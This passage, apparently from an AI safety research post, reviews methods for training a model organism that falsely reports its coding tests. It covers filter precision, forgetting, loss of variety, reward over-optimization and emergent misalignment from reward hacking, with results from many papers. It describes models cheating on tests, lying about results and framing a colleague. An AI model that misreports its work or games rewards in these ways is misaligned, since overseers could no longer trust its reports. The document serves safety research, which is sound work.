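Shenfeld and colleagues found a relationship between KL divergence and forgetting, but Chen and colleagues dispute its strength. The correlation is 0.52 across the 18 results in the table. Training Qwen on its own responses to knowledge questions gave a divergence of only 3.0 but a drop of 14.0 points, while training Llama on Countdown with GRPO gave a divergence of 70.6 and no drop.

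Some of this disagreement comes from combining the tasks. Divergences are far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks whatever the method, so a given value means something different there. When the correlation is calculated separately for each task from the same figures, it is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. These correlations are high, but each comes from six results, and they mostly reflect the gap between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT.

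In four of the six rows comparing the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL divergence caused less forgetting. The estimates used only 100 prompts each, so some of these results could be noise, but the pattern doesn't support using KL divergence to choose between two sets of training data.

A later test also gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured forgetting in instruction following and math. More KL divergence correlated with more forgetting on one training dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another. Each correlation again came from only six results.

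These exceptions are less surprising given the theory, which bounds forgetting by the divergence on the old prompts. Divergence on the new task can be used in its place only if changes spread from one set of prompts to the other in a regular way. That may be true across versions of a small network trained on digits but not across language models trained on different kinds of text.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may matter more than any of this. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher's token probabilities, and found that fresh responses were not consistently better than stale ones for retaining other skills. With the KL divergence in the order that SFT uses, a lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting and kept accuracy on the new task about the same. Chen and colleagues also found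 that a lower rate reduced forgetting, but their models then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs. Small steps may have been enough in distillation because it provides information about every token. Chen and colleagues' result is more relevant to filtered self-training, though a lower learning rate is still worth trying before doing more sampling.

### One huge harvest or many small ones

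For keeping other skills, the evidence favors many small harvests, because resampling between passes limits how stale the examples become.

However, the comparison by Chen and colleagues changed both how fresh the responses were and how often the model saw each one. With a single harvest, the model trained on every response twice, whereas resampling gave it new responses in each epoch. A harvest large enough for a single pass would avoid the repetition but not the staleness, and it might do better than their results suggest. The comparison also doesn't show that every final model must train only on fresh data. Fine-tuning on responses collected over a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself, which is encouraging for developers who restart from the base model and train it on a later model's harvest.

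Several rounds also require less sampling, which supports the same conclusion, although a very small first batch of filtered outputs may contain only a few versions of the false report.

### How variety shrinks

A model can keep its other skills and still lose most of its ways of doing one thing. KL(base‖model), the divergence that best predicts forgetting, barely changes when this happens to a rare behavior, because it weights changes among the passing responses by ε, the base model's probability of producing a passing response. Suppose training makes false reports half of all responses and also changes the split between the two kinds of false report from 90/10 to 50/50. The change in the split adds only 0.00004 nats to KL(base‖model), but 0.26 nats to KL(model‖base).

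Some narrowing happens even without a filter. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) describes an experiment in which a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 3,000 trivia questions and was trained on all its answers, with the process repeated for five rounds. The model's entropy, which is its average uncertainty about the next token, fell by 60% between the first set of answers and the fifth, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token. Entropy is zero when the model always makes the same choice.

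In theory it needn't fall at all, because a model has nothing to learn from exact samples of its own output. The usual training loop departs from this in two ways. It trains on each answer more than once, which draws the model toward those particular answers. It also uses top-p sampling, which here drew only from the smallest set of most likely tokens with a combined probability of at least 95%. Changing these choices gave the following results:

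| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | about 100% (one run) |

The third and fourth rows involve the same number of training steps, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the harm from repetition. Under the standard loop, overall accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but this hid a larger drop, from 86.7% to 80.0%, among the fifth of answers in which the model was most confident.

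Top-p sampling is especially risky when collecting examples of a rare behavior. If a false report depends on a token with a probability of 0.0001, and the model is almost certain of another token, a 95% cutoff excludes the false report no matter how many responses the researcher draws. Researchers who want such examples should therefore sample without truncation.

### Variety under a filter

Selecting which outputs to train on can also reduce variety. Xiong and colleagues attribute the later slowdown of the corrected RAFT, which trains only on correct responses, to its loss of variety. Its entropy fell much faster than under GRPO for both the Qwen and the Llama model, and its divergence from the base model grew faster at first. Leaving out failures therefore had a drawback in this experiment, although it seemed harmless for retaining other skills in the studies of forgetting.

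The correction in the training rule stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since sampling. Raising that limit to 28% for the Llama model kept entropy steadier and improved results late in training. The higher limit lets unlikely tokens gain more probability before reinforcement stops, so some of the narrowing came from this setting rather than from filtering itself.

Another way to detect narrowing is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. A model that becomes more reliable but less varied improves on pass@1 and stalls or declines at larger k. Costello and colleagues reported both figures over four rounds in which they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 2,000 fresh correct solutions to school math problems, with one pass per round at a low learning rate:

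| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 41.9% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| pass@20 | 76.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

The model could still solve nearly all the problems it could solve before, so repeated filtering doesn't necessarily cause a collapse. After the first round, pass@1 rose another 5 points while pass@20 hardly rose, so the later rounds mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. In a single round with 6,000 solutions, training on human-written solutions made the model less reliable than training on its own (44.0% against 51.6% on pass@1) but let it solve a wider range of problems (85.6% against 81.0% on pass@20).

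Other results vary by task. *OptProver* (2026) used expert iteration to train a model to write computer-checkable proofs, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose, mostly in the first round. On medical questions, *Better, Faster* (2026) extended two standard forms of filtered self-training to five rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose and then fell, possibly because easy questions supplied too many examples. A variant that collected more hard examples kept improving.

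The starting pass rate may also determine whether repeated training is stable. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) varied it from 6% to 78%. Accuracy gradually fell over the rounds on the easiest tasks, and became unstable and sometimes collapsed on the hardest. Even the hardest tasks had a pass rate 600 times that of the false report.

### When successes are rare

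*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) reports the closest measurements to the coding assistant's situation. They selected programming problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved in at most two of 64 attempts, then fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions. Sampling four solutions per problem yielded a correct one for only 42 of the 1,833 training problems.

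The researchers compared this with a method that first prompts the model to list several approaches to a problem. The model then writes one solution for each approach, which is supplied as a hidden instruction, and they discard any solution that mentions the instruction. The fine-tuned model is given only the original problem. The table shows average results on hard problems from two other benchmarks.

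| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions, 4 ordinary samples per problem | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions, 64 ordinary samples | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| The same 64, at a higher temperature | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Correct solutions, 4 varied samples | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect solutions only, 4 varied samples | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

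Training on sixteen times as many ordinary samples barely helped, probably because most of them repeated the approach that the model already favored. Varied solutions that failed the tests were better training data than ordinary ones that passed. On problems this hard, ordinary samples seem to lack variety more than they lack correct answers. Later RL didn't make up for the lack of variety. It reached a pass@64 of 10.9% starting from the model trained on four ordinary samples, 11.4% from the base model, and 16.0% from the model trained on varied correct solutions.

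A researcher could borrow this method by asking the coding assistant to list different ways of misreporting its tests, then sampling each one. The samples would cover more kinds of false report, but the assistant would be following instructions to misbehave, and makers of model organisms use filtering to avoid that. Sampling from a wider range of coding tasks would probably add less variety, but the false reports would still be unprompted.

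## What the filter lets through

A researcher who wants false reports can only train on responses that the classifier has labeled as false reports. Fine-tuning raises the probability of all these responses, including the mislabeled ones, because the loss does not distinguish them from real examples. Rejection sampling still targets the base model's distribution conditioned on passing the filter, but with an imperfect classifier, this differs from the distribution conditioned on misbehaving. The difference can be large for a rare behavior, since even a low false-positive rate can mean that most of the responses that pass are mislabeled.

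### Mistakes can outnumber a rare behavior

Suppose the classifier passes every false report but also 1 in 1,000 honest responses, perhaps because they quote an old test log. It classifies 99.9% of all responses correctly. But ten million responses contain only about 1,000 false reports, and about 10,000 honest responses pass by mistake, so only about 9% of the responses that pass show the real behavior. The mistakes also raise the base rate ε, which counts everything that passes, from 0.01% to 0.11%.

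In general, let b be the true rate of the behavior, c the share of real cases that pass, and f the share of other responses that pass. The share of the harvest that is real, called the filter's precision, is

precision = c · b / (c · b + f · (1 − b))

To reach 90% precision at b = 0.0001, the classifier could wrongly pass only about 1 in 90,000 honest responses. Missing false reports does much less harm. If a stricter threshold missed half of them but wrongly passed a hundredth as many honest responses, precision would rise from 9% to 83%, and the researcher would need only twice as many samples to collect the same number of false reports.

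More rounds don't fix a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same response. Selection multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so there are still ten mistakes for each false report. With perfect imitation and random tie-breaking, repeated best-of-16 gives:

| Round | Responses that pass | Real false reports | Real false reports with a perfect filter |
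|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 25% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 99% | 9.0% | 34% |
| 4 | 100% | 9.1% | 99.9% |

The first two rounds look almost the same as they would with a perfect filter. A researcher who tracked only the pass rate would think the third round had succeeded, although 91% of the responses were still honest.

Random mistakes are much less of a problem. Suppose the classifier passes any honest response with a probability of 1 in 1,000, whatever the response contains. The honest responses in the first filtered set are then ordinary ones, and few responses like them would pass a second time. If the model imitated that set perfectly, 9% of its responses would be false reports, and these would make up 99% of the next filtered set. Running the classifier twice on the same responses would show how much of its error is random.

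RL with the same classifier also fails to distinguish the two kinds of passing response, since both earn a reward of 1. But without a KL penalty, the RL objective doesn't favor preserving the ratio between them. A run could end with almost all real false reports or almost none, depending on which kind the network learns more easily. Fine-tuning on a finite set of filtered outputs could also shift the ratio toward the kind that is easier to learn, though its loss penalizes a model that stops producing either kind.

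### What a second check changes

A second check can be much cruder than the first and still raise precision. Suppose it also catches every false report, wrongly flags 1 in 100 honest responses, and makes mistakes independently of the first classifier. The number of mislabeled responses falls from 10,000 to 100, while all 1,000 false reports remain, so precision rises from 9% to 91%. If the second check misses half of the false reports, precision is still 83%.

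The second check's errors must be independent of the first's. If the second check is a similar model that is also misled by an old test log, it might pass half of the first one's mistakes, and precision would reach only 17%. Precision depends on the second check's error rate on responses the first has already passed, which can differ from its overall error rate.

The second check needs to run only on the 11,000 responses that passed the first, so it can use far more time or compute per response. It could rerun the code and compare the log with the assistant's claim, or a person could read the responses. Reading even 100 of them would reveal the problem, because about 91 would be honest. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a manual search of the small set of supposedly honest solutions found two or three cheating ones that the judge model had missed.

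Making the behavior more common before filtering also improves precision. If a change of context raised the rate of false reports to 1%, 91% of the outputs kept by the original classifier alone would be real examples. Methods such as the reflection that McKee-Reid and colleagues used can therefore increase both the number of real examples and their share of the filtered data, as long as they don't also raise the rate of mistakes.

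### When higher scores stop meaning better responses

A filter that scores responses can fail gradually. At first, higher-scoring responses are better. With more selection, a growing share of the gain in score comes from the scorer's errors, and eventually true quality may fall while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in the experiment that Buck later cited. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, and its preferences trained smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized language models against the smaller scorers and tracked the large model's "gold" score. With d as the square root of KL(model‖base), these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

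best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

α and β are fitted constants that depend on the method and the scorer, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

In the first formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If quality peaked at best-of-32, or 2.5 nats, it would return to its starting level at about best-of-60,000, or 10 nats. Few developers would draw 60,000 responses per prompt. But four rounds of best-of-16 with perfect imitation reach about the same divergence with only 64 draws per prompt, so repeated self-training can reach a level of over-optimization that a single round rarely would.

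Gao and colleagues warn against comparing RL with best-of-n by KL divergence, because RL used more of it. At equal scores from the smaller reward model, RL had a lower gold score than best-of-n at first but reached a higher peak.

Independent noise in the scores can't explain the decline. If a score is true quality plus independent Gaussian noise, and quality is also Gaussian, selecting for high scores always raises average quality, but by less than it raises the average score. In the earlier Gaussian example, quality rises half as fast as the score. The scorers in the experiment must have had errors of another kind, such as a tendency to overrate certain unusual responses.

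More data and larger scorers helped. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The models being optimized reached their best gold score at nearly the same KL divergence whether they had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on human preferences and found that the RL formula also described their win rates well. Correcting for response length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

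### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimize against a scorer trained on a given number of comparisons. In their model, the true quality of each possible response is an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain in true quality ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

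K is the KL divergence from the base model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt.

The minimum combines a limit from the divergence with a limit from the data. Under the first limit, a policy K nats from the base model can't gain more than σ√(2K). Shifting the mean of a Gaussian by that amount gives a divergence of exactly K nats. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a share p is relevant to the prompt, and carry no information about any others. Even someone who knew which of the relevant responses was best could gain only as much as the largest of about 2pM Gaussian draws.

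Optimizing beyond about ln(pM) nats therefore brings no further gain and risks exploiting the scorer's errors. Each additional nat of useful optimization requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on quality by only 38%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model compare up to 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the results. The square-root-of-logarithm form fit the data with an R² of 97% to 99%, both for best-of-n and for direct reweighting of the base distribution.

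If comparisons on one prompt gave no information about the others, the limit with 300 pairs per prompt would be ln(601), or 6.4 nats. Repeated best-of-16 would exceed that limit in its third round, at 7.3 nats. Comparisons usually carry over between prompts to some extent, so the real limit is probably higher. Collecting new comparisons on the latest model's responses would also raise it. The limit doesn't apply to a program that checks a mathematical answer against the correct one, because that filter isn't trained on a limited set of preferences.

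### What else the selected responses teach

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can select for traits it doesn't test. Suppose that 20% of the coding assistant's responses sound confident, but 80% of its false reports do. If the classifier keeps only the false reports, 80% of the responses it keeps will sound confident, even though it never checks tone. Fine-tuning on those responses will reinforce the confident tone along with the false reporting.

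*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* proves a similar rule for best-of-n. Selection increases a trait that becomes more common as the score rises, and more so for larger n, while it reduces a trait that becomes less common. A developer can check which case applies before training by sorting a sample of responses by score and counting how often the trait appears in each tenth.

The rate of misbehavior in the paper's own counts was mostly flat, varying by less than 10 percentage points across the score range. Selection should therefore have had little effect, but fine-tuning still changed the models. Training on the single most probable answer to each prompt, without any selection, lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points on average and barely changed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. Training on whichever of three answers the model was most confident in raised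 sycophancy by 4.2 points, and selection by an outside reward model also raised it.

All of these runs used SFT on the model's own outputs, so their results apply directly to filtered self-training. They suggest that some changes come from selection and others from the retraining itself. But the models had already learned the misbehavior from earlier fine-tuning, and sycophancy increased mainly in models without instruction training. In one comparison, the increase was 19.8 points for the pretrained Llama models and about zero for their instruction-tuned versions.

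Reasoning also goes unfiltered when the filter checks only the answers. This probably explains why gpt-4o-mini cheated more after training on its own honest solutions in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. The filter correctly kept only honest answers, but the model had written the reasoning before them under a prompt that encouraged cheating, and 20% of the reasoning texts noted that a test was wrong.

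One commenter suspected that the filter had mainly kept problems on which cheating was unnatural, so the model learned to talk about cheating where it couldn't cheat. But the experimenters randomly chose one honest solution for each problem, so even problems with frequent cheating could contribute an example, which weakens this explanation. The commenter also predicted that removing every text that stated an intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect on other models, but the post doesn't report this experiment. Mislabeled data is a less likely explanation, because the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

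Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, sees it as evidence that reward strengthens the computations that led to an answer, not only the answer. Another commenter argued that training clearly makes the written reasoning more likely, because that text is in the training data. It is less certain that training also strengthens the internal process that originally produced the text, because gradient descent tends to make whatever change most easily raises the probability of those tokens. The experiment supports the first claim much more than the second, especially as the model had to learn to write the text without the prompt that first produced it.

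The same problem can arise in RL when the reward depends only on the final answer, because the reasoning before a correct answer is reinforced too. A developer could also check the reasoning, but the check would miss bad intentions the model doesn't state, and several rounds of selection could make these unstated intentions more common.

### Traits that no reader would notice

Some traits pass through a filter even when nothing in the text seems to express them. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy of a model on harmful examples from one narrow area, which made it misaligned. They then used this copy as a teacher. It answered ordinary prompts, and a judge removed any responses that looked misaligned. With Llama 3.1 8B, a fresh copy of the original model fine-tuned on the remaining answers gave misaligned responses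 57.6% of the time on the test prompts, up from 6.7%. When the teacher answered math problems instead, the rate was 25.6%.

In another experiment, the student wrote its own responses and the teacher only supplied the probability of each token in them, but the transfer still occurred. Filtering out misaligned responses before each update removed 15% to 20% of the samples, but the student became as misaligned as it did without the filter.

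In both experiments, a separate teacher supplied the text or the token probabilities, so neither is filtered self-training. The fine-tuning result matters most for developers who restart from the base model and train it on a later model's filtered outputs. If RL or earlier rounds had made the later model misaligned, removing its visibly bad responses might not protect the restarted model. Askin and colleagues cite a similar result from a production coding pipeline, where filtering out episodes with reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that came with it.

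### From a narrow behavior to a broad one

A model that learns to lie about tests might also become less honest in general. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on a narrow misbehavior leads to worse or different misbehavior in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with hidden security flaws. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. That experiment used SFT on examples the models had not written.

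MacDiarmid and colleagues then reported the effect under reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their models learned to cheat on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training and then showed misaligned behavior on unrelated tests. Later safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misaligned behavior in chat tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained when the models worked as agents.

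Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models, also using RL. The models cheated consistently, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent. Olmo models that had learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents had average misalignment rates of 5.7% to 12.8% across six tests. The 12.8% rate came mostly from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. It averaged 2.4% on the other five.

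The documents may also have caused some of the misalignment. In two of the four models, they raised average misalignment before any RL. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned in control runs on tasks without loopholes, which makes the effect of learning to cheat less clear for that model. When the researchers combined the documents with hints in the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but became less misaligned than its comparison models.

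RL runs on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b in 2026 produced reward hacking with essentially no broader misalignment. These runs used a wider variety of coding tasks, and the models were given no hints or documents about the loopholes. Both models learned many ways to cheat, used some of them on unfamiliar coding tasks, and sometimes found new ones. But their scores on the same six misalignment tests stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Telling the models during training that cheating was evil didn't change this.

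Ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code made both models broadly misaligned, so they aren't immune. One possible explanation is that a model trained on varied tasks learns a collection of separate tricks, while one trained on a few loopholes that always work learns something closer to a general character. Another is that documents about reward hacking present it as a single trait, which the model may associate with bad intentions. The runs differed in too many ways to distinguish between these explanations.

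The framing of the documents may matter less than this suggests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, then used RL on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, though in these runs the prompt did hint at the loopholes.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a version of o3-mini that had learned to hack rewards and a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking, each with a baseline that did not hack. Both hacking models scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed some misaligned behaviors. Reward hacking thus seems to lead to broader misalignment less reliably than insecure code does, however the model learns it.

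### How far the misalignment spreads

SFT doesn't always cause emergent misalignment either. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping earlier may therefore avoid much of it, which matters when training makes many passes over a small set of filtered outputs. In the paper's medical experiments, stopping earlier avoided one measured form of emergent misalignment, a general increase in untruthfulness, in 67% of cases.

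Whether the misalignment spreads to a new situation seems to depend on how closely that situation resembles the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the distance between a model's internal representations of the training data and of the new situation strongly predicted how misaligned the model would be. Askin and colleagues found that the kind of task mattered more than the topic. If this held for the coding assistant, training on false test reports would be more likely to produce false reports about a database migration or a flight booking than bad advice about code. Both papers' results came from SFT on examples the model hadn't generated itself.

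### Does it help if the model wrote the examples?

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, come closest to testing this with filtered self-training. They used a system prompt to instruct GPT-4.1 to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions. They then filtered out refusals, correct answers, responses that hinted the answer was deliberately wrong, and responses containing any word that began with "a". The rule about the letter "a" made the data differ from the model's usual output, so there was something to learn. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of the remaining answers, keeping the system prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Qwen3-32B's answers to the same questions.

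When asked unrelated questions under the training prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on its own answers caused no misalignment under a similar but harmless prompt or under one with the opposite instruction. In a further experiment with a longer prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited considerably from training on its own text, but Qwen3-32B did not.

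So training on a model's own words can reduce the spread, but doesn't reliably prevent it. Dubiński and colleagues also found more misalignment when the training text was less probable under the model. This pattern is hard to apply to rare false reports collected from the model's own outputs, because the text would be almost as probable as usual on average, but the few tokens that commit the model to the lie could still be very improbable.

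This experiment is also an imperfect guide because the system prompt told the model to answer wrongly, which gave it an innocent explanation for doing so. Training a model on false reports that nobody asked for might affect its behavior more broadly, because those reports have no such explanation. The RL results are also only partly comparable, since those models learned from new attempts at many stages and often had hints about how to cheat.

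If the filter lets through a mix of good and bad outputs, any broader misalignment that results from training on them could be harder to detect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful responses. With 10% insecure code, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when a system prompt asked for answers formatted like code. With 20%, the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt was 22.3%, close to the 25.0% with 90% insecure code.

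If only 9% of the collected responses are actually false reports, fine-tuning on them might likewise produce a coding assistant that passes general honesty tests and misbehaves mainly on prompts that resemble its training tasks.
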